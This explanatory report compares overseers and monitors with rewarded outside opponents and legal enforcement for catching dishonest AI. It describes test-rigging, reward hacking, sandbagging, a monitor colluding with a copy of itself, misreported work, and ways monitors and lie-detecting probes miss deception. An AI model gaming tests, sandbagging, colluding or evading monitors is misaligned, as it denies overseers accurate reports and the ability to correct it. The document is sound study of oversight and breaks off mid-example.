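# Who should catch dishonest AI: an overseer at the time, or opponents with a motive to look

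## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems now write software, answer customers and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they sometimes mislead the people who rely on the results. To catch this, developers usually have an overseer check the system's work. The overseer can be a person, a team or another AI model. Some researchers would add a rival AI system with a reason to attack the first one's answers. Courts have long let private people expose wrongdoing after the fact and keep part of the money recovered. How to divide the work among these three depends on the kind of dishonesty, how soon it does damage, and who is able to notice it.

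### A coding agent that altered its tests

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI model that can edit files and run commands, to write a function that calculates customers' bills. She gives it a file of automated tests and tells it not to change that file. The agent cannot get its code to pass two of the tests, so it rewrites them, runs the file again, and reports that the code passed all tests.

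Coding agents sometimes behave dishonestly in ordinary use. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI lab Transluce had a model read 8,600 real coding sessions and judge the agents' conduct. Among the sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset, 1.8% contained severe cases of an agent overselling its work, and 1.9% severe cases of an agent weakening the tests or reviews meant to check it. Some agents reasoned in writing that they should not disable a test, then quietly disabled it. Researchers can also provoke dishonest behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), some test files required two different outputs for the same input, so no honest solution could pass. One way to cheat was to write a function that counts how often it has run and changes its answer accordingly.

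Training probably explains much of this. Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is the share of tests passed, doctoring a test raises the score as much as writing working code. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists many ways to do this, including changing test settings, timeouts and retries. The tests matter so much because people no longer read all the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) says that agents produce more code than any developer can review, and that oversight comes to rest on the test suite alone.

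Several parties could find out what the agent did, at different times. A monitor, here a second AI model that reads each command as the agent issues it, could flag the edit within seconds. It has the best view of the act but cannot see the harm that follows. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, AI companies, outside testers and governments already use such monitors. A rival model, which the developer rewards for finding faults, could rerun the original tests before she accepts the code. Weeks later, an employee might compare versions of the test file and realise that the company has sold the software as fully tested. A customer, who has the best view of the harm, might find out months later, after paying wrong bills, and would probably never see the test file.

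### Honesty, truthfulness and deception

Whether the agent lied depends on how the terms are defined. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for rules on what AI systems may assert, defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful, so a false statement proves only that the system either said something it did not believe or believed something false.

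The agent's report exposes a gap in this scheme. It may be literally true, since the code passed every test then in the file. Evans and colleagues would weigh each reading of an ambiguous statement by how likely a listener is to adopt it, and the developer surely took "all tests" to mean the tests she supplied. But some misleading statements have only one reading. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) borrows an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

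So honesty has to include not trying to create false beliefs by other means, as well as saying only what one believes. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues go further and call an act dishonest insofar as it gives the other party objective reasons for distrust. By that definition, the edit to the test file would be dishonest even before the agent wrote to anyone. They also hold that honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, and it is far from clear that a coding agent qualifies.

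To deceive is to cause a false belief in pursuit of some end, whether or not anything false is said. Researchers disagree about what mental states it requires. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a widely cited definition by Park and colleagues, in which an AI system deceives when it regularly leads others to believe false things in a way that serves some end other than the truth. Under this definition, the system needs no beliefs or goals of its own. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) contains a similar test, in which an algorithm deceives if it leads someone to accept a false proposition and does not itself operate as though the proposition were true. Such definitions are useful for counting incidents but less useful for explaining them, because a model that repeats a common misconception and a model that picks a falsehood for its misleading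 effect may produce the same sentence.

### Why a lie is harder to establish than a falsehood

The developer can show in minutes that what the agent said was false by restoring the original test file and running it. To show that the agent lied, she has to establish what it believed and, on most definitions of lying, what it was trying to achieve.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why it is so hard to tell strategic deception from habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may not be thinking about what its owner believes; it may just have learned that whining opens the door. In the same way, a coding agent may have learned to end every job by announcing success. Changing the circumstances can help distinguish the two. If the agent stops claiming success when it has reason to expect a rerun of the original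 tests, that suggests strategy rather than habit.

Role-play and changed beliefs also make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had difficulty persuading it otherwise and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed about itself. A model that believes a false claim is not lying when it repeats it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of AI honesty, infers a model's beliefs from the consistency of its answers and counts a statement as a lie when it contradicts those beliefs. Yet Smith and colleagues found that larger, newer models mostly judged the benchmark's scenarios implausible, and one answered with stage directions, as if writing fiction. An agent's written reasoning is better evidence when it states an intention to mislead, but it does not always reflect how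 the model reached its answer, and future models may be able to deceive without writing any reasoning down.

People who have to reach verdicts on dishonesty tend not to require proof of intent to deceive. Transluce's judge checks whether a reasonable user would be misled when the agent had accurate information available, regardless of intent. Similarly, under the U.S. Code's *False claims* provisions on fraud against the government, a person acts "knowingly" even through reckless disregard of the truth, and the government need not prove a specific intent to defraud.

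Evans and colleagues take the same approach to AI with their standard of negligent falsehood, which covers statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. They would compare the statement with what other current systems say in a similar situation, because a test based on the particular system's ability would reward companies for deploying systems that look weak. They also give two reasons for preferring this standard to a rule against lying. First, a developer could evade a rule against lying by building a system whose beliefs nobody can read. Second, training that rewards both useful falsehoods and passing an honesty check may produce a system that sincerely believes the falsehoods.

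The drawback of a rule about falsehoods is that it misses Mary's answer, which is technically true. The proposed remedy, called truthfulness amplification, is to ask follow-up questions. For example, the developer asks the agent whether it changed any test file. The agent can then no longer mislead the developer with a technically true sentence, and a false denial is easy to check.

### Certifying systems beforehand, judging statements afterwards

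*Truthful AI* also proposes two kinds of institution for enforcement. A certifier tests a system before release and vouches for it. An adjudicator rules after release on whether a disputed statement or system met the standard.

Certification requires a lot of access and testing. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in a thousand, the certifier needs thousands of inputs to estimate the rate, and those inputs must resemble real use. The certifier must also know that the developer later deploys the same system. Adjudicators judge statements made in real use, but they depend on someone having recorded the statement and its context, on someone challenging it, and on a power to punish. In the billing case, a certifier would have had to set the agent a task hard enough to elicit dishonesty. An adjudicator could start from the customer's bill and work back, provided the company kept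 the log.

Evans and colleagues suggest that combining the two institutions may work best, since each has blind spots, and they worry about political capture of both. They also describe a possible third body, more like a consumer watchdog, which would try to get deployed systems to state falsehoods and would publish the results.

Two of their observations apply to every arrangement discussed below. An AI system can lie without a human accomplice, so there may be no insider to report it. When a system understands a subject better than its evaluators do, they must either penalise claims they cannot verify, and lose the benefit of its knowledge, or accept those claims and let it lie freely. In 2021 the group could assume that a panel of human experts would beat AI on almost any question, but that assumption is much less safe now.

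### Who looks, when, and what follows

Certifiers and adjudicators differ in when they act, but this distinction doesn't specify who looks for dishonesty or what happens to the offender. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) classifies legal methods along similar lines, by when the law intervenes (before an act, after it, or after harm), whether it prevents or punishes, and whether private parties or officials initiate it. For dishonest AI, the corresponding choices are when to look (before anyone relies on the output, during the work, or after harm), what follows (retraining, withdrawal of the system, or payment), and who looks (a person or model assigned the job, or one that stands to gain from a discovery).

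In private enforcement, people who are not public officials detect and pursue rule-breaking and take their pay from the proceeds. Shavell argues for a private role because, where victims or witnesses already know who broke the rule, giving them a reason to come forward costs less than having officials find out for themselves.

In a qui tam suit, a private person, the relator, sues on the government's behalf for a share of what the suit recovers. The relator need not be a victim, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Qui Tam*. The main American statute, the False Claims Act of 1863, concerns government money and makes the defendant liable for three times the government's loss plus a penalty. The employee in the example could use it if the company had knowingly billed a federal agency for "fully tested" software, but not if all its clients were private. In September 2026, a federal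 appeals court rejected one constitutional objection to qui tam suits and sent others back to the trial court, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026).

A class action is one lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims, usually run by lawyers who take their fee from the recovery. The result binds absent members, win or lose. Collins (2026) gives the main policy reason for class actions in his Georgetown course notes, *Class Actions*: pooling small claims creates an incentive to sue. A $40 billing error isn't worth hiring a lawyer over, but 50,000 of them come to $2 million.

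| Design | Who looks | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Assigned: a model or person the developer chooses | During the work | A halt to the action; retraining |
| Audit | Assigned: usually an outsider with special access | Before release, or after an incident | Published findings; retraining or withdrawal |
| Debate | Self-interested: an AI system that gains by beating another before a judge | Before anyone relies on the answer | A verdict, which can serve as a training reward |
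| Red teaming | Both: people or models with an assignment to make the system fail, often with rewards for success | Mostly before release | Retraining, delay or withdrawal |
| Qui tam suit | Self-interested: the relator, often an insider | After a false claim on government money | Payment to the government and the relator |
| Class action | Self-interested: injured people and their lawyers | After harm | Payment to the class and its lawyers |

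Self-interested checkers do not have to come late. In debate, a self-interested opponent challenges an answer before anyone relies on it, while an auditor with an assigned task may arrive after the damage. METR, for example, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR's *Hugging Face Incident Report* (2026) states that the investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models. The last column of the table does not show a difference that matters more for AI than for people. Retraining changes the system that misled someone, but a damages award falls on the company and improves the agent's conduct only if the company then trains or supervises it better.

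### Three positions and where they part

Some people favour a primary overseer, with an assigned job and full access, who should catch dishonesty as it happens and before anyone acts on it. Others would leave much of the catching to later opponents who profit from exposing dishonesty, and would count on the prospect of having to pay to make developers careful in advance. The third group wants an opponent inside the oversight process, with a motive to find the doctored test, to attack the agent's report before the developer accepts it.

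They part on these points:

- How much an overseer can see. An agent may alter tests in ways its monitor misses, and a monitor that misses them raises no alarm about its own failure.
- Whether money can repair the harm. A refund puts a wrong bill right. It does little for an injury that nobody can undo, or when the company cannot pay.
- What a stake in the outcome does to accuracy. Someone who earns money or reward by finding faults looks harder, and also has a reason to allege faults that are not there.
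- How AI systems and their developers respond to penalties for the lies that others detect: with fewer lies, or with better hidden ones.
- Whether a judge who knows less than both opponents can tell which of them is right.
- What the record shows, both about who has caught AI systems misbehaving and about whether private lawsuits in other fields have deterred fraud or mostly paid lawyers.

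## The case for relying on a primary overseer

The first argument for a primary overseer is that it can see more of the evidence. The customer in the billing example sees only a wrong bill. The company that trained the coding agent can read the agent's written reasoning and the log of its commands, including the one that changed the test file. It can also record the agent's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Because it has the training history, it can find out whether doctored tests earned a reward during training. All this assumes that the company runs the model itself, because when customers download a model and run it on their own machines, they hold the logs.

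The company can also put the agent back in the same situation a few hundred times, while a plaintiff's lawyer has only one transcript, if the company kept it. Changing one detail in each run helps the company tell whether the agent's behavior was strategy or habit.

Part of this advantage has been measured. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small lie detectors on the answers of four language models, varying how much access the detectors had to each model. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Detectors trained on 3,000 answers without activations averaged 0.90. Detectors given activations from a single layer of the model reached 0.92 after training on 100 answers and 0.98 after 3,000. The paper also cites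 an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it questions did not.

An overseer can also act before anyone relies on a false report, by holding back the command that edits the tests. If the company finds that its agent does this often, it can retrain the model, and the correction reaches every user of the next version. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, expresses a more general hope that reliable lie detection could let developers find and fix failures one after another, when they might otherwise get only one chance.

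Finally, some lies have no victim who could complain. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that the company releases it, which researchers call sandbagging. Customers never see that test. FAR.AI worries about a model that deceives its evaluators, passes, and after release does something like poisoning the training data of later models. An overseer could check the model before it deceives its evaluators, whereas a lawsuit could begin only after the harm was done.

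### How the tools work

Most current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. A monitor receives the task, the reasoning, the commands, the answer and a description of the misconduct to look for, and returns a suspicion score. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the action or calls a person. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a version tested at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the monitor grades from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the other model lied, and a grade of 8 or more counts as a lie.

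Reading a model's reasoning helps because developers generally try not to reward or punish it in training, so the model has little reason to keep its plans out of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, researchers planted a hint in a question and checked whether a monitor could tell that the hint had changed the answer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. However, monitors did very badly on one test of whether models tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI also asked models afterwards whether they had done anything "sketchy", but the replies were less useful than the reasoning the models wrote while working out those replies.

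*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that readable reasoning is useful only if a monitor can pick up what is in it. FAR.AI built two models to show how that can go wrong. One wrote code that worked only for the single test case it had, then argued that this was acceptable. A small monitor accepted the argument, even after a warning to watch for this trick. The other, itself a monitor, judged nearly every transcript accurately but always passed bioweapons help that came from a copy of itself. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that, in models of up to 31 billion parameters, monitoring sometimes failed even when the model could not do the task without writing down its reasoning.

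A probe reads activations instead of text. To build one, researchers collect honest and deceptive answers, often by telling a model to be truthful or to lie. They record the activations at one layer and fit a list of weights, *w*, that separates the two groups. When the model gives a new answer of *T* tokens (word pieces), with activations *h₁* to *h_T*, the probe computes

*s* = (*w·h₁* + *w·h₂* + … + *w·h_T*) / *T*

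and flags the answer if *s* exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers trigger it. The calculation costs almost nothing, so a company can run it on everything, and it may catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. Cooney and colleagues added a variant that asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at the yes or no. The model can answer falsely and still give itself away.

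Consistency checks look for contradictions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists cross-examining a model over several turns and comparing its behaviour across tasks. In an odder method, the overseer asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, and a classifier looks for a telltale pattern in how strongly the model leans towards each answer. With a coding agent, the simplest check is to compare its report with the log. The obvious weakness of questioning, as Smith and colleagues point out, is that a lying model may keep up the lie.

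### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers as usual, then receives a further message asking for a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed them, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. The coding agent could therefore keep its reward for passing the doctored tests and earn a second one by admitting what it did. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line where offenders can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds.

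The argument for why confessions should work is based on how often honesty and deception succeed. If an honest attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, training will favour the trick. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time. But a model that cheated can easily point to the line it altered, and the judge can easily check it. If the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time, a true confession earns more reward on average than a false one.

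OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, using a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge accepted them as correct. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate over training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of runs. That is a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fifth of runs, it failed to confess in about 22% of the runs in which it misbehaved.

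OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous. A sandbagging test gave a less reassuring result. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but left out the reason, which was to stay below the score at which the company would not deploy it. An overseer looking for deception needs that reason most. Barak and colleagues also concede that a model may confess honestly when asked about something but not mention things people did not think to ask about.

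Other researchers have varied the design. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate set of weights that stays switched off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the reporter cannot change how the model behaves. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), some models trained on a narrow set of falsehoods reported a general habit of giving false information. Such reports are useful to an overseer who has the training data and wants to know what else the model learned from it.

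### How many lies the detectors catch

A detector can miss lies or flag honest answers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) calls for a low rate of both errors, because missed misconduct is unsafe and too many false alarms overwhelm the people who have to follow them up. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that false alarms can penalise a model for being honest.

In the best-known probe result, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and the figure fell a long way when they corrected it. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the work of Gemini agents through a smaller model and probed that model's activations for signs of falsified reports. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared six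 detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models.

| Detector | Test set | Lies caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | Lies that researchers prompted | 73.2% | 1% |
| *AgentDecept* probe | Falsification by Gemini agents | 56.8% | 2% of neutral turns |
| The same probe, stricter threshold | The same runs | 18.9% | 1% of neutral turns |
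| Best of six detectors in Al Zami and colleagues | Liars' Bench | 47% at most, on any model | 1% of honest answers |

The *AgentDecept* probe missed four lies in five at the stricter setting, despite an AUROC of 0.979. Even at the setting in the first row, most of its flags would be false alarms when lies are rare. If 10 answers in 10,000 were lies, the probe would catch about 7 of them and also flag about 100 honest answers. An overseer who has the logs and can rerun the model can sort through those flags, whereas an outsider could do little with them. That is the best reason to think imperfect detectors are worth having inside a company.

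A bigger worry is that detectors often fail on kinds of lie they were not trained on. With full access and the most data, the detectors of Goyal and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. More training data made them worse at detecting some lies. The likely reason, which Al Zami and colleagues review, is that a probe may learn something that merely accompanies lying in its training set, such as negation or a style of writing. Liars' Bench includes a set in which models deny knowing the answers to dangerous questions, so a lie and an honest reply can be the same sentence. On this set, the benchmark's standard probe for one Llama model scored 0.12, which means it tended to rate honest answers as more likely to be lies than the actual lies.

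### Whether anyone can validate a deception detector

Every figure above depends on correctly labelled test answers. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough reliable labels for strategic deception, the kind that most worries safety researchers. Whether an answer is strategically deceptive depends on what the model believes and wants. Researchers who study animals can at least assume that their subjects want food and safety, but those who study language models have to guess at both beliefs and wants, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

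In one part of Liars' Bench, for example, a user asks for a single-letter answer and says that the correct one will help build a bioweapon. When Smith and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma model, it often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Since it explained this openly, it probably wasn't trying to deceive the user, even though the wrong letter alone looks like a lie told to protect the public.

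The paper considers several ways around the problem. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are sound for present models, but a detector that passes a test using those labels may recognise only talk about deceiving. Fine-tuning a model to lie may teach it to do so by reflex, without any intention to deceive. The paper accepts that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but argues that nobody can check this, and a company would want it checked before stopping a release because a detector had fired.

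Cooney and colleagues replied by building better test cases. They trained 13 models to hide something and kept only the runs in which the model's reasoning showed that it knew the truth. One model believes that the user is a woman, uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, and denies knowing her gender when she asks. In new situations, the better of the two base models acted on its hidden belief about gender 78% of the time, which makes it less likely that the behavior is just a reflex.

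The three detectors that use activations or word probabilities did badly on the models trained to lie. Their median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. When researchers simply told models to lie, the medians were 0.81 to 0.85. A judge that read the reasoning of the trained liars scored 0.82, but its task was easier because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

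That selection is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have detected the lie some other way, so the test set leaves out any lie that no method can yet detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model has a goal of escaping" are well out of reach. They think it more plausible that detectors can serve as one signal among several, and a detector that picks up misbehaviour in general may be enough for that.

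FAR.AI argues that a strategically deceptive model, which lies only when it expects to go uncaught and keeps its lies consistent, probably has to keep track internally of the truth and of the fact that it is hiding it. A probe could read this internal record. The probe would not need to be as capable as the model, and the model could not collude with it because a probe has no goals of its own. FAR.AI also expects models to have more trouble hiding from probes than from monitors that read their output. Whether they do depends on training, which this report discusses later.

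This is a reason to expect that probes can work, and Smith and colleagues don't deny that they might, but it does not supply the missing labels. Al Zami and colleagues compared a model's activations after questions it could answer with its activations after questions nobody could answer, with the same scripted denial of knowledge following each. They used the difference to tell lies from honest denials. This worked on two of the four models, barely worked on another and failed on the last. Some models do seem to carry a readable trace of what they know, but an overseer cannot assume that the next model will.

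The objection is weaker for coding agents. If an agent edits a test file and reports that it left the tests alone, an overseer can find the edit in the log and act on it without settling what the agent believed. Smith and colleagues themselves see promise in studying agents that take real actions, though they warn that motives are hard to read there too.

### When the overseer would rather not know

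All of this assumes the overseer wants to find lies. The overseer usually works for the company that sells the model, and a finding can delay a release, require the company to tell a regulator, or give evidence to people who sue it. The company can find less without covering anything up, by testing fewer situations, defining misconduct narrowly, or raising the threshold for flagging it. The probe in *AgentDecept* caught three times as many lies at one setting as at the other, and a company using either setting could truthfully say it monitors its agents.

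Overseers have motives too. Someone whose salary or next contract depends on the company may come to share its view without being asked to, which economists call capture. Outsiders will struggle to notice, because the company also holds the records that would show what its overseer missed. FAR.AI says that companies may have internal evidence of how well their monitors work at scale, and that outside researchers are designing their own tests without full information.

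The law doesn't necessarily fill the gap. Goyal and colleagues write that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger California's reporting rule, which covers only narrowly defined critical incidents. They add that the outside investigators had six days, seven agreed questions and no way to query the main model involved. None of this proves that a company has hidden a finding, and companies do publish some unflattering results, including OpenAI's on the test where its monitors did badly. But a company could leave findings out, and outsiders can't tell how much it could leave out.

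People who favour a primary overseer can accept this and propose one that doesn't answer to the company. Goyal and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from a few evaluators with deep access inside the company to many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. Companies resist giving access to protect trade secrets and private data. The lie-detection experiment is encouraging here because nearly all the benefit of seeing inside a model came from the one layer nearest its output. A company could give an auditor that layer and withhold the rest.

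A company that fakes the evidence is harder to catch. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues imagined a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different, similar input. They used 1,500 small classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. An auditor who saw only the final yes or no could do no better than guess. Detection improved when the auditor could see the raw score behind the decision and the last layer, and improved again with the layer closest to the input. If this holds for language models, an auditor who must check the company as well as its model will need to see much further inside the model than one who checks only for the model's lies.

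## The case for rewarding opponents who find lies later

A salaried overseer earns the same whether or not it finds a lie, and may do better by not finding one. Becker and Stigler studied this problem in public officials in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). An inspector gains little from catching a firm, while the firm may have to pay a large fine, so a bribe larger than the inspector's gain but smaller than the fine leaves both better off. An AI auditor is more likely to be tempted by the prospect of having its contract renewed than by a bribe.

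One remedy for bribery is to pay enforcers well and dismiss them if they turn out to be corrupt. Suppose a developer would pay an auditor 200 to bury a finding, and one buried finding in five comes to light, in which case the auditor loses both the bribe and the job. The auditor has no financial reason to take the bribe if the job is worth at least 800 more than the next best one, because a one-in-five chance of losing 800 offsets a four-in-five chance of keeping 200. If only one buried finding in fifty comes to light, the job has to be worth 9,800 more. High salaries are therefore an expensive way to prevent bribery when buried findings are unlikely to come to light.

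The other remedy is to pay the enforcer the fine. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, summarise the plan: private people and firms would investigate and prosecute offenders, a winner would keep the entire fine, and a loser would pay the defendant's legal expenses. Enforcers would have no reason to accept a bribe smaller than the fine, and offenders would save nothing by offering one as large. Enforcers would earn money only by winning cases. England used a similar system for centuries. It had no public prosecutors, and the authorities paid bounties for convictions and shared fines with whoever caught the offender. England gradually gave the system up during the nineteenth century.

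For AI, the opponents who collect the fine might be security firms, rival developers, or customers who use their own models to read old transcripts. The developer doesn't choose them and can't tell them what to test, which partly addresses the worry about an overseer who would rather not know about lies.

### What users and later checkers know

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do and looks for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let affected people and groups complain, and investigates their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that a Congress that mostly waited for complaints might be supervising efficiently, even if it looked inattentive.

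Suppose a coding agent does a million jobs a month and tells a certain kind of lie in 100 of them. An auditor who reads a random 1% of the transcripts can expect to read one of the 100. If one in ten of the misled customers works out what happened and complains, the auditor has ten cases to look at.

Sampling is a smaller problem for AI developers than for Congress, since a monitor can scan every transcript. But the transcripts alone don't show what a customer's bill should have been. That information is scattered among thousands of customers, and a developer would struggle to collect it in advance.

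Some lies are also easier to detect later. An agent might report that it moved a company's records to a new database without losing any. Checking this on the day could mean comparing millions of rows, but six months later a clerk might notice that an invoice is missing. If the developer keeps the log, next year's models can also search it for lies that this year's monitor missed. This is probably the best argument for rewarding opponents who find lies later when AI systems are improving quickly. Its weakness is that the developer usually keeps the log and would have to pay the fine, which creates a conflict of interest.

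Alarms also depend on somebody noticing. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, note that victims of an accident or a broken contract usually know who wronged them. The victim of a dishonest AI often knows whose product it was but not that it lied. Sandbagging on a safety test may have no victim to complain. Landes and Posner point out that societies leave crimes without such a victim, such as tax evasion, mostly to public enforcers.

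### The fine that deters

If a lie does harm of 100 and enforcers catch one lie in ten, the fine needed to deter lying is 1,000. A company that lets its agent lie then expects to pay 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, equal to the harm. In general, the fine is *h*/*p*, the harm divided by the probability of detection. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) traces the formula to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century.

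At this fine, a company will tolerate the lie only if it gains more than 100 from it. With AI, the gain is often the money saved by not training or supervising the agent well enough. The company has to pay the fine because an AI agent owns nothing, and Polinsky and Shavell recommend charging the employer whenever an agent cannot pay. This leaves open whether a late penalty on the company can affect the AI itself.

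Searching for lies costs money, and a higher fine can reduce the amount of searching needed. With a fine of 2,000, enforcers need to catch only one lie in twenty to keep the expected fine at 100. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker suggested that society should keep replacing searching with higher fines until the fine reaches the most that offenders can pay. The ideal expected fine is slightly below the harm. A company that is only just deterred by an expected fine of 100 would gain almost 100 from its lie, so stopping it benefits society very little but still requires paying for more searching.

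A public enforcer can combine a high fine with little searching because its budget does not depend on what it collects. Landes and Posner think this explains why legislatures keep enforcement budgets small. When they wrote, the US tax authority had repeatedly told Congress, without success, that spending more on enforcement would bring in far more than it cost. The authority also paid informers at most 10% of the tax recovered, which is hard to explain if the aim was to catch as many evaders as possible.

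### Why enforcers who keep the fine may search too much

Private enforcers search harder when the fine is higher. Suppose each catch costs 500 when enforcers catch 5% of lies, 1,000 when they catch 10% and 2,000 when they catch 20%. New enforcers will join as long as a catch brings in more than it costs. A public enforcer instead aims for an expected fine of about 100, the harm from one lie.

| Fine | Enforcer | Share of lies caught | Expected fine per lie | Search cost per lie |
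|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Public or private | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 2,000 | Public | 5% | 100 | 25 |
| 2,000 | Private | 20% | 400 | 400 |

If the fine doubles, the public enforcer can cut its search costs by three quarters, but private enforcers quadruple theirs. Companies would then spend up to 400 to prevent a lie that does 100 in harm, perhaps by making agents that refuse to report any result they cannot prove. This is Landes and Posner's over-enforcement result. Competition makes the over-enforcement worse because each enforcer ignores that its own searching deters liars whom other enforcers hoped to catch. A monopoly enforcer would take this into account and search less, though in their analysis still too much.

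The result depends on several assumptions, and they fit AI unevenly.

Rewarding opponents for finding lies makes sense only if the lies are hard to detect. If victims already know who wronged them, nearly every offender gets caught, the fine need only cover the harm and the cost of enforcement, and extra searching earns nothing. A customer with a visibly wrong bill is close to this situation, but a customer whose software passed doctored tests is unlikely to know about the deception.

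Landes and Posner also assume that public and private enforcers have the same costs. A developer's overseer can read logs and activations that outsiders cannot, so outsiders may spend much more to catch each lie. But AI makes it much cheaper to search whatever outsiders can see. If catching each lie in the example cost half as much, private enforcers would catch 20% of lies even at a fine of 1,000. Cheaper searching reduces the waste per lie, but the fine then has to come down or companies will overreact.

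Their calculation counts an offender's gains as gains to society. That is reasonable when a company saves money on supervision, because supervision uses resources, but much less reasonable when it trains its agent to mislead customers. Polinsky and Shavell note that leaving such gains out makes more deterrence desirable. So for deliberate deception, the objection to over-enforcement is mostly about the money spent on searching.

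The rule must also forbid only what lawmakers want to stop. Most rules are too broad, and public enforcers deal with this by ignoring trivial violations, but private enforcers prosecute any violation that pays. A law against false statements by AI could cover a chatbot playing a character or rounding a number, and someone would sue over both. Landes and Posner admit that a public agency can also use its discretion to overlook the offences of its political friends.

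Finally, they compare private enforcers with an ideal public one, and they acknowledge that this does not establish a case for public enforcement. A company's own overseer may be far from ideal, and if it hardly searches at all, people who search somewhat too hard could easily do better.

### When fines cannot pay for enough searching

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, found that private enforcers can also enforce too little, and tend to when the harm is large. They have to cover their costs out of fines, and if they deter almost everyone, there is almost nobody left to fine.

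An example adapted from one that Polinsky solved shows both problems. In it, each of 100 companies can save money by supervising its agent badly, but the agent then tells one harmful lie. The savings are spread evenly from 0 to 200. No company can pay a fine of more than 1,000. Searching costs 250 for each percentage point added to the chance of detecting a lie, however many lies there are.

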